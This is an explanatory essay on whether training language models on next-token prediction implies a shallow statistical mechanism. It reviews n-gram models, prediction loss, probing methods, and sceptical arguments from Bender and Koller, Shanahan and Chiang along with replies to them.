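# Does a simple training objective imply a simple mechanism? The argument from next-token prediction

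## Next-token prediction and the inference drawn from it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks that developers first train on this task, called next-token prediction, using an enormous body of text. Other kinds of training follow, but next-token prediction usually takes longest.

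Many people infer that if a model was only trained to guess the next word, then guessing words is all it can do, and that it must do this by exploiting which words tend to appear near which others. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) lists "glorified autocomplete" and "just next-token predictors" among the slogans that have become folk theories, or informal explanations that inflate one real feature of these systems into an account of the whole. "Folk" here describes the style of explanation, not the speaker's expertise, and many AI researchers talk this way too.

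The question is how much we can learn about the mechanism (the computation the trained model uses to get from a text to a prediction) from the training objective (the quantity the model is trained to lower or raise). To answer it, we need to know fairly exactly what the objective is.

### From text to probabilities

Before a network can process a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a German example in which 12 words from the title of an Einstein paper become 27 tokens, including three for *Energieinhalt* ("energy content").

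The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

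The program writes text by repeating the same operation. It picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to *Charles* and, once *Charles* has been added, to *Darwin*.

All this arithmetic depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

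### Prediction loss and gradient descent

Training requires a number for how badly the model predicted. For a single token, that number is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 1/2 pays 1 bit, one that gave it 1/4 pays 2 bits, and one that was certain and right pays nothing. The prediction loss, whose technical name is cross-entropy, is the average over all T predictions in a text:

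L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

For a text with only those two predictions, which had probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, the loss is 1.5 bits. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual token, not on how the model computes that probability. Two models with entirely different internal mechanisms therefore have the same loss if they give the same probabilities.

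Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It starts from more or less random parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

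new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose the text continues "So long and thanks for all". The model gave *all* a probability of 0.44, which is 0.56 short of certainty, so the update raises the score for *all* in proportion to 0.56. It lowers the scores for *the*, *your* and *that* in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To do this, it slightly adjusts every parameter that contributed to those scores, including the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes grammar rules or facts about Darwin into the network, and nobody chooses its mechanism. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

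"It predicts the next token" can describe either how developers trained a model or how the model produces text. During pretraining, the network always works from the true preceding text, even where its own best guess was wrong. When it generates text, it works from its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that people often conflate these two phases under one name. Only the description of training is a claim about the objective. The description of generation is about the format of the output, which the model produces one token at a time, much as a person types one character at a time.

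### What counting can and cannot do

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. An n-gram model is a predictor that uses only how often each token followed the last few tokens in its training text. The smallest useful version, the bigram model, looks back exactly one token. Here is a complete training text for one, treating each word as a token:

*Anna dropped the glass and the glass broke.*
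*Anna dropped the ball and the ball bounced.*

And here is the complete model:

| Last word | What followed it in the training text | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | dropped (2 times) | dropped 1 |
| dropped | the (2) | the 1 |
| the | glass (2), ball (2) | glass 1/2, ball 1/2 |
| glass | and (1), broke (1) | and 1/2, broke 1/2 |
| ball | and (1), bounced (1) | and 1/2, bounced 1/2 |
| and | the (2) | the 1 |

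This method uses only shallow statistics, meaning regularities in which tokens occur near which others, without representing what the text is about or who wrote it. Such a table can still capture both grammar and facts about the people who produced the text. In this one, nouns follow *the*. In a table that Jurafsky and Martin built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, *Chinese* is about six times as likely as *English* to follow *want*, which reflects the callers' tastes and has little to do with grammar.

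Given the words "Anna dropped the glass and the", the Anna model uses only the last word, *the*, so it puts 1/2 on *glass* and 1/2 on *ball*. The word that identifies the fallen object comes two words earlier, and the table doesn't use it. The same limitation affects whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, and "Anna dropped the glass and the glass broke" contains four even choices, so its probability is 1/16. The model gives the same probability to "Anna dropped the glass and the ball bounced". The true sentence, in which the glass breaks, has a loss of 4 bits. A predictor that kept track of which object had fallen, and of how far the story had got, would have a loss of 1 bit, all of it from the first mention of the glass. The table gives *cup* a probability of zero, so the loss on "Anna dropped the cup" is infinite.

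A longer window helps, and a table indexed by the last three words handles both training sentences perfectly. But it fails on "Anna dropped the glass on the kitchen floor and the", because "glass" falls outside the window. The window can't keep growing, since the number of possible word sequences soon exceeds what any text could contain. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with Shakespeare, whose works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows some 844 million different pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. A four-word model of Shakespeare has so few options at each point that it ends up copying him. Only six continuations exist after "It cannot be", and one of the sentences they generated from the model came straight out of *King John*. Engineers can avoid assigning zero probability to unseen sequences by moving a little probability to them from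 common ones. This prevents infinite losses but doesn't help the model recover which object Anna dropped.

Still, counting predicts text better than the toy example suggests. For models based on counts from 38 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 using only single-word frequencies, 170 using pairs and 109 using triples. The university teaching slides *Language Modeling with N-grams* ask students to complete "I noticed three guys standing on the". They acknowledge that arbitrary knowledge of the world could help, but say that fairly simple counts can do "pretty well".

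According to *The Objective Wars*, a history of training objectives, a neural network first beat n-gram models at next-word prediction in 2003, when Yoshua Bengio's model achieved a perplexity 10 to 20 percent lower than the best of them. The n-gram models gained nothing from sequences longer than three words, while Bengio's kept improving up to five. Today's models take in tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook nevertheless introduces a large language model as "just a (much) larger version" of the earlier kinds. That is true of the task, but whether it is also true of the mechanism is the question in dispute.

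### Prediction as a measure of knowledge

Before any of these networks existed, the mathematician Claude Shannon used prediction to gauge how much people know about a language. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, describes a game in which a person guesses an unseen passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after each mistake. In one passage, the player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, counting spaces. Most mistakes fell on the first letter of a word or syllable, because the sentence could continue in many ways at those points. In a second version, the player kept guessing each character until correct, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters.

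Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate limits on how unpredictable English is. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.76 bits of uncertainty. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to about 4.0 bits, and knowing how common each three-letter sequence is lowers it to about 3.1. For a human player who could see the previous 100 letters, Shannon estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

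*The Objective Wars* observes that Shannon used prediction only as a measuring instrument, not to train anything. It is harder to say what he measured. He credited speakers with "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", in which he included words, idioms, clichés and grammar. But the players were people reading about a room and a lamp, and they could use anything they understood about rooms and lamps. "Statistics" in this broad sense covers whatever makes the next letter more predictable, which is much more than the counts in a bigram table. Much of the quarrel over "mere statistics" comes from confusing the two senses. A low loss shows that a predictor has captured a lot of what makes text predictable, but not in what form.

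### Probes and interventions

To find out the form, researchers have to look at the network's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from those numbers. One could run a network on thousands of sentences about dropped objects, record its activity at the second *the*, and train a probe to tell from the recording whether a glass or a ball fell. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information was there to read. (On the bigram table it would do no better than chance, since at that point the model has nothing to go on but the word *the*.)

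However, Potts warns in *Analysis methods in NLP* that a very powerful probe may find things that are in the probe but not in the model. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels as well and count only how much better it does on the real ones. Even a sound result shows only that the information is available. The network might produce it as a by-product of some other computation and never use it to make predictions.

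An intervention tests whether the model uses a pattern in its internal activity. The researcher changes that activity, for instance by replacing the pattern that goes with a fallen glass with the one that goes with a fallen ball, and checks whether the probability shifts from *broke* to *bounced* as the hypothesis predicts. *Probes and Validity*, a set of research notes, ranks this kind of causal result above every other kind of probing evidence because only it provides evidence about whether the model uses the pattern.

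### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the inference from the objective looks like this:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next token.
2. That objective is simple.
3. A system trained on a simple objective learns a simple mechanism.
4. So the model does only shallow statistics.

People usually state only the first and last of the four steps and leave the listener to fill in the middle, so it can be hard to tell whether someone is making the argument at all. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan once wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) cites the remark as an explicit statement of the view it opposes. But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan disowns the reductionist reading, regrets having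 written that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". One can therefore accept a version of step 1 without accepting step 4.

When people call a language model "just" a next-token predictor, the word "just" tends to replace the missing steps in the argument. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why someone who wants a strictly reductive description should stop at tokens. Underneath the predictions there is only linear algebra, so the model could equally be called a number cruncher. Hardly anyone calls it that, because the description is true but leaves out too much. Grzankowski and colleagues think "next-token predictor" has the same defect at a higher level of description. They also distinguish the claim from the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which is about meaning, since a mechanism that predicts the next token might in principle use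 meanings to do it.

The obvious objection to step 1 is post-training, in which models are trained further on other signals such as human ratings. Step 2 is true of the formula, which fits on one line, but a short formula can set a hard task. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which several authors reject. *Large Language Models* (2023) grants that the objective is simple but replies that the argument overlooks the complex ways in which models represent information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a fallacy to claim that a model could not possibly capture some mental capacity because its operations are merely next-token predictions. It argues that the learning objective is often not enough to settle such questions, which require evidence about what the network acquired in training.

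Step 4 also does not follow from step 3, because "simple" and "shallow" are different properties. The rule for adding two numbers is simple, but it is not shallow, because it computes the sum instead of looking up which digits tend to follow which. A bigram table is shallow, since it records only how often one token follows another, yet for a real vocabulary it may need hundreds of millions of entries.

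Perhaps for this reason, many people rely on a different third step, that surface statistics are enough to do well at the objective, so training did not have to produce anything else. This version is better because it leads directly to shallow statistics without step 2. The problem is what counts as doing well. A perplexity of 109 is good compared with 962, and counting is enough to reach it. But gradient descent does not stop when predictions are good enough. It keeps adjusting the parameters as long as training continues and some small change still lowers the loss. For the argument to work, surface statistics would have to be enough to reach the loss that actual large models reach, which depends partly on how low the loss can go.

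Either version can serve as a proof or as evidence. As a proof, the argument needs its third step to hold without exception, so a single system with a simple objective and an elaborate mechanism would refute it. Most people who use the argument probably mean something weaker, that next-token training makes a shallow mechanism more likely. A single counterexample would not refute that claim, and the bigram table slightly supports it. The table's counts are the values that minimise prediction loss for a model that looks back one word, so in this case the objective did produce only shallow statistics.

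The weaker version cannot explain differences between models that share the objective. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained on baseball and another on baking. Both predict tokens, but that does not explain why the baseball system is hopeless on how to whisk an egg. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in text that models generate, makes a similar argument, that the next-token objection does not explain why a pattern has its particular shape or why three differently trained models diverge.

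The weaker version must also be weighed alongside everything else known about a model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts at even odds that a model is shallow and takes the objective to favour shallowness by three to one. Their confidence that it is shallow rises to 75 percent. Then an intervention gives a result that is ten times more likely if the model tracks the situation in the text than if it does not. The odds of shallowness fall to three to ten, and confidence in step 4 falls to about 23 percent.

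## What sceptics conclude from the training objective

Sceptics have drawn at least five conclusions from next-token prediction: that a language model grasps no meaning, that it has no communicative intent, that it knows nothing, that it isn't conscious, and that its mechanism is shallow. Only the last is step 4 of the argument. The other four concern what the model's words connect to, or whether it has a mind, and some of them could be true of a system with a very elaborate mechanism. A good case for one conclusion can therefore leave the others open, even when the same author holds several of them.

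### Meaning and the octopus

The most carefully built sceptical case is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), where Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot learn what the text means, even in principle. The argument depends heavily on their definitions of form and meaning. Form is whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which a speaker uses e. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

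A further relation, C, links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. A listener works out the conventional meaning and then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where the listener has to realise that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. Text contains the expressions but not the intents or conventional meanings they are paired with, so on this view a learner can't recover either relation however much text it gets.

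They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is hyper-intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and can't see either island. Over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately, and it notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

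At first this works, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, so it can only draw on B's replies to messages that looked similar. B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well accept the reply, but Bender and Koller say that only A gives it meaning. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same plea.

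Bender and Koller also give two shorter, less dramatic examples. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to give the output of a program. In the other, a model gets English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and their point is that the unfairness comes from training data that leave out what the tests ask for.

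The octopus story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction that the octopus's messages will sooner or later diverge from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. Bender and Koller say that advising A about the bear requires an accurate mapping from words to things. Today's chatbots give sensible advice to a person who is facing a bear and has some sticks. One can conclude either that they have learned something about bears and sticks, or that the task never required meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

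Bender and Koller considered translation programs that researchers had begun to build from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples to learn from. If such programs became accurate, they wrote, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That protects their conclusion about meaning, but the conclusion then puts no limit on what a text-trained model can do, so we can't infer from it how simple the model's mechanism is.

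The claim that text is only form is also open to doubt. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the unit tests in code on GitHub, which are short programs that specify what another program should return for a given input. They reply that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests. But a model that predicts code has to predict the unit tests too, and it predicts them better if it can work out what the tested program returns. Whether gradient descent finds a way to do that is an empirical question that the definitions can't settle.

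The story assumes that the octopus uses a crude method, which doesn't follow from the prediction task. Suppose B would have built the catapult and reported that the rope kept snapping. Then "Cool idea, great job!" was a poor prediction of B's reply and would incur a high loss. Training the octopus to lower its loss would push it to predict better.

### Intent and knowledge

A year later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a stochastic parrot joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, with no reference to meaning. Their argument again rests on the training history: "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" (quoted in *Deflating Deflationism*, a critique of such arguments by Grzankowski, Keeling and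 colleagues, 2025). They conclude that nothing the model writes is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Readers supply the intent themselves, because they are used to text that people wrote on purpose.

The training objective supports some of the sceptics' conclusions better than others. A network that has only ever completed documents plausibly does not aim to tell anybody anything. But a list of what the training data left out doesn't show whether the network contains a model of the world. That depends on its mechanism, which researchers can investigate with probes and interventions.

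Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, shows how one can deny that language models have intent without reducing their mechanism to counting. Lin writes that a model given the words "Mao Zedong was" has no opinion of Mao to report and only continues the text. Lin calls such models proficient in language use but not language users. But Lin credits them with knowledge of syntactic rules and semantic relations and an ability to infer the structure of a task, and distinguishes them from a machine that looks up stored conversations. Lin doubts that they can acquire good models of the world, because nothing connects their tokens to the world.

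In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) discusses knowledge rather than meaning. According to Shanahan, when we give a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast amount of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. The model does the same kind of thing when it answers "the Shire" to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, or "little star" to "Twinkle twinkle", even though the first completion is true of the real world, the second is true only of Tolkien's, and the third is just the next part of a rhyme.

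Shanahan then compares a man, Bob, with a simple chatbot, BOT. Alice asks each of them which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice asked a question, will hear his answer and will be influenced by it. He could also look at a map if she doubted him. BOT has neither this understanding nor the ability to check. Shanahan allows that BOT's underlying model might "know" that *Burundi* tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, a person can know that *little* follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

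Shanahan doesn't deny that training could have produced mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge", but argues that, whatever the mechanisms are, they can't be sensitive to truth, because the model on its own has no access to a world it could check its words against. The lack of access doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Someone who has only read about Burundi can't check those accounts against the country itself, but can still notice that one book contradicts twenty others. True reports of a place tend to agree with each other, so text carries some information about which statements are true, though much less than a visit would.

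Shanahan, whose paper supplied the "engineering fact" quotation, is more cautious about reasoning and leaves the mechanism open. The rules of logic hold whatever the subject, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without ever having met a squirgle. Shanahan also rejects the idea that a model pastes together fragments of its training text. But to trust its arguments fully, one would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism that follows the logic.

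In the 2024 clarifications, Shanahan rejects the reductionist reading and explains that the project was always about how to use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein. "Language models do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. The word applies most naturally to creatures that can go and find things out, as someone unsure whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look in.

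Shanahan ranks systems by how well the word "belief" fits them. A bare model, which only returns probabilities, is at the bottom. A chatbot built around it comes next, followed by systems that also take in images, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a virtual body. Using the word requires less caution at each stage. The same pretrained network could sit inside all of these systems, so for Shanahan, whether the word applies depends largely on what the network is connected to, and only partly on the objective that trained it.

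### Chiang on fictional characters

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues against chatbot consciousness in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, an essay that *The Atlantic* published in June 2026. A model given the opening "The following is a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan" will write a coherent dialogue, and nobody thinks that either character is conscious. If the opening instead introduces a helpful AI chatbot and a user, the model still writes both parts, and both speakers are still fictional characters. If the model then stops at each of the user's turns so that a real person can type those lines, the person may feel that someone is there, but Chiang argues that nothing fundamental has changed and that the chatbot is exactly as fictional as Caesar. He compares the process to the old game of writing a sentence by repeatedly tapping the middle word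 that a phone suggests.

Chiang then writes that taking the idea of conscious language models seriously is the same as taking seriously the idea that every Microsoft Word document containing a conversation has dormant minds in it, which wake when somebody opens the document. The passage is reprinted in *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

No conversation with an AI could change Chiang's mind by itself. A video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri, however sharp the picture, wouldn't persuade Chiang that anyone had gone there, because nobody has yet landed on Mars or reached the moons of Jupiter. The corresponding intermediate steps for AI would be an agent with a body that survives as well as a lizard, then one that copes with new situations as well as a mouse, then ones with the social life of wolves and the toolmaking of chimpanzees. It would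 be worth teaching such agents to communicate, perhaps with a board of buttons, only after those steps. Chiang says other routes may exist, but they would need an enormous amount of evidence.

The essay drew several direct replies. The philosopher Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, thinks current models probably aren't conscious but objects to giving "sentence continuation" as a reason for thinking so. A human baby is a mass of particles, a collection of cells, an organism and the child of Mr and Mrs Jones, all at once. Shevlin sees no more reason why "continues sentences" should rule out a description in terms of minds. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, points out that an actor playing Caesar doesn't have Caesar's experiences but does have experiences of their own. Wiblin adds that a Word file is static even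 when open, whereas a running model is computing. Wiblin also objects that producing one word at a time doesn't mean thinking only one word ahead. Models that write verse have turned out to choose rhymes at least a line in advance.

Wiblin responds to the Alpha Centauri argument that we can dismiss the video because we understand spaceflight. We have no comparable understanding of how experience arises, so we can't say which intermediate steps are necessary. This seems right, but it supports only uncertainty about whether a model is conscious, and Wiblin agrees that a model's text alone can't show that it is.

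The dialogue argument does show that a vivid character need not be conscious. But it would work just as well if a novelist had written the conversation. Caesar would still be fictional, even though the novelist knew a great deal about Rome. The argument therefore doesn't settle what the writer, human or machine, had to compute to produce Caesar's lines.

### Superfluous and excluded explanations

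Grzankowski and colleagues classify such arguments in two ways. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation of a model's behaviour is unnecessary because a simpler one is enough. Others are meant to show that the model's history or workings rule out a mental explanation. Either can be based on how developers trained the model or on what it does now, which gives four kinds. The examples in the table follow theirs.

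| | A mental explanation is superfluous | A mental explanation is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | The training text is full of people describing their experiences, so a model's reports of experience need no experience behind them. | Predicting words and living among speakers can both lead to coherent text, but only living among speakers leads to understanding. |
| Appeal to what the model does now | An apparent assertion is a successful next-token prediction, so there is no need to assume a belief. | Outputs come from matrix multiplication, a process without a body, and only a body can feel pain. |

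The argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* belongs at the top right. Chiang's essay contains more than one kind of argument. He treats consciousness as unnecessary in the Caesar dialogue, but rules it out when he requires a body.

An argument from superfluity works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the plainer one is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think both conditions are harder to meet than people realise.

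Two explanations of the same behaviour often don't compete. Most people accept that a neurological account of why someone reached for a glass can be true alongside "she was thirsty". A sceptic who thinks prediction rules out reasoning in a machine needs to explain why brain chemistry doesn't rule out thirst in a person. Next-token prediction on broad data also covers a very large collection of tasks, and some of them are reasoning problems. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem, so the fact that the model was predicting a token can't show that it wasn't reasoning.

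Shanahan used almost the same sentence to make the opposite point, that we are asking only for likely words. Both descriptions of the task are correct, but we can't infer from either how the model solves it. A shallow method would work for this sentence, because the syllogism is so familiar that a table indexed by the last three words could fill in *mortal* after "therefore Socrates is". But the table would have no entry for "therefore Gilfred is", so a model that completes that phrase with *splonky*, and does the same for any invented words, must be using the form of the argument in some way. Shanahan suggests that it may have acquired a fairly general ability to complete patterns, which wouldn't guarantee valid reasoning but would be much more than a table of counts.

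Sometimes the explanations do compete, as in Grzankowski and colleagues' example of a model that describes feelings. Its training text contains countless first-person descriptions of feelings, which plausibly explhave its output completely. A model needs information about pain and how people talk about it to predict what they write about it, but it isn't clear that being in pain would improve the prediction. To predict the end of an unfamiliar syllogism, however, it needs some way of reaching the conclusion. The training objective is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a model's reports of experience than to doubt its successes at reasoning.

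The second condition is that the plainer explanation be better. Its usual advantage is that it assumes less, but that decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits every output a model could give, right or wrong, equally well. An explanation that credits the model with keeping track of what people believe is more specific. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. If a model succeeds because it can keep track of beliefs, it should also succeed on other stories about mistaken beliefs.

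Sceptics can answer that they make predictions too, for instance that small changes to the story will make the model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns. Next-token training is compatible with both surface matching and a general ability to track beliefs, so the prediction can't come from the training objective. This reply seems decisive against using the objective as a complete explanation. The real disagreement is over surface matching, which is a claim about mechanism that tests can confirm or refute.

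Arguments from exclusion rely on the idea that the right history is necessary. Grzankowski and colleagues compare them with a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so the line doesn't represent him by itself, although people see it as a picture. But the ant's line matches Churchill by accident, whereas a language model's sentences match human writing because training repeatedly adjusted the model to fit it. The comparison suits the claim about intent much better than a claim that the model's words have no systematic connection with anything.

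The sceptic also has to show that the model lacks the supposedly missing ingredient. Grzankowski and colleagues think it entirely plausible that a model learns to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or in later training on human ratings. Even if the model does lack the ingredient, it may not be necessary. For example, cognitive scientists still dispute whether consciousness requires a body, so an argument that assumes it does will persuade only one side.

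### When a lower description rules out a higher one

Many of these arguments mistakenly rule out a mental capacity because a model "merely" predicts tokens. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. It would be just as absurd to argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, or that brains can't think because they are only neurons firing. Such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the capacity in question.

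Some low-level descriptions do rule out higher-level features, because they state a limit that no rearrangement of the parts can overcome. "Hammers striking strings" leaves room for harmony, but "one hammer striking one string" rules out a chord. Similarly, the bigram table looks only at the last word, so it can't keep track of which object Anna dropped.

Saying that a model "predicts the next token" doesn't limit what it computes, since a table of counts, a grammar or a simulation of the scene being described could all predict tokens. Saying that it "multiplies matrices" rules out little more, although a particular network has a fixed number of layers and a limit on how much text it can take in, which might rule out particular computations.

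In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that looks up a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it. It converses as well as a person, but philosophers generally agree that it isn't intelligent, because of how it arrives at its replies. If a language model worked this way, the sceptics would be right about its mechanism, but next-token training alone doesn't establish that it does.

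### Who has to show what

Sceptics can accept that a simple training objective does not imply a simple mechanism, and reasonably reply that this shows only that a richer description of the model is possible. Training on next-token prediction is compatible with a model that reasons or keeps track of what a text describes, but also with one that does neither. Anyone who says that a language model does either of these things still needs evidence from the model itself.

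Fluent text is weak evidence of a sophisticated mechanism. Bender and Koller recall that people formed attachments to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. It is also a serious possibility that a language model just looks up stored answers, as the imaginary machine Blockhead does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites experiments in which neural networks memorised millions of examples with random labels, where there was no principle to learn, and notes that a language model's training text includes a great many questions with their answers. The paper therefore proposes treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. Psychologists who study animals have long followed a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, and look for a simple explanation such as a reflex before crediting an animal with something more sophisticated. The paper argues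 that the evidence does refute the Blockhead hypothesis for language models.

Adrian de Wynter's *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026; abstract reprinted on Language Log) makes the demand more playfully. De Wynter built and trained a small neural network inside the video game. Anything powerful enough, including LEGO, could run such a computation, and people would probably interpret the same behaviour differently if it came from plastic bricks. De Wynter takes no side on whether language models have human-like attributes, but argues that anyone who studies the question empirically needs explicit criteria for measuring them.

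Grzankowski and colleagues instead think it reasonable to attribute undemanding mental states, such as belief, to a system that behaves as if it had them, until someone gives a reason not to. They are more cautious about consciousness. The choice of starting assumption matters most where no agreed test exists, as with consciousness. It matters less for the mechanism, which researchers can investigate by changing the task or intervening on the network.

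Sceptics who hold that the mechanism is shallow also need evidence, and Bender and Koller cite some good examples of how to provide it. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks in text, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then added negated versions of the test items, so that cue words such as *not* no longer hinted at the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Another test asks whether one sentence follows from a second. BERT had been relying on how much their wording overlapped, and it did significantly worse than chance when researchers wrote sentences for which the overlap was misleading.

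## Whether current models are trained only to predict the next token

Step 1 of the argument, that developers trained the model only to predict the next token, is true of base models but not of the chatbots most people use. Developers also put these chatbots through post-training, which involves scoring the model's own answers. This is easy to miss because "next-token predictor" can mean several things.

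### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

The phrase "next-token prediction" can describe how developers trained a model, the form of its output, or what it computes internally. Each description can be true without the others.

A chess program that prints its moves produces one symbol at a time, as a person typing does, but it chooses the moves by searching through possible games. Engineers can take a network trained to predict the next token, replace its last layer and use it to sort email into spam and not spam, after which it no longer outputs text. Someone who silently guesses how a sentence will end is predicting text without producing any, and they learned the language mostly by talking to people.

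The argument is meant to show something about what the model computes internally, and the form of the output is especially poor evidence for that.

### What a model can compute one token at a time

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proved that producing one token at a time barely limits what a system can compute. The theorem covers even linear predictors, which are about as simple as next-token predictors get. A linear predictor scores each candidate token by adding up fixed weights, one for each token already in the text, and outputs the candidate with the highest score.

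On its own, such a sum can't even compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and otherwise gives 0. No choice of weights and cut-off gets all four cases right. But the predictor can do it by writing down one intermediate token first:

- intermediate token = 1 if (first bit + second bit) is at least 2, otherwise 0
- answer = 1 if (first bit + second bit − 2 × intermediate token) is at least 1, otherwise 0

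If both bits are 1, the intermediate token is 1, and the second sum and the answer are both 0. If only one bit is 1, the intermediate token is 0, and the second sum and the answer are both 1.

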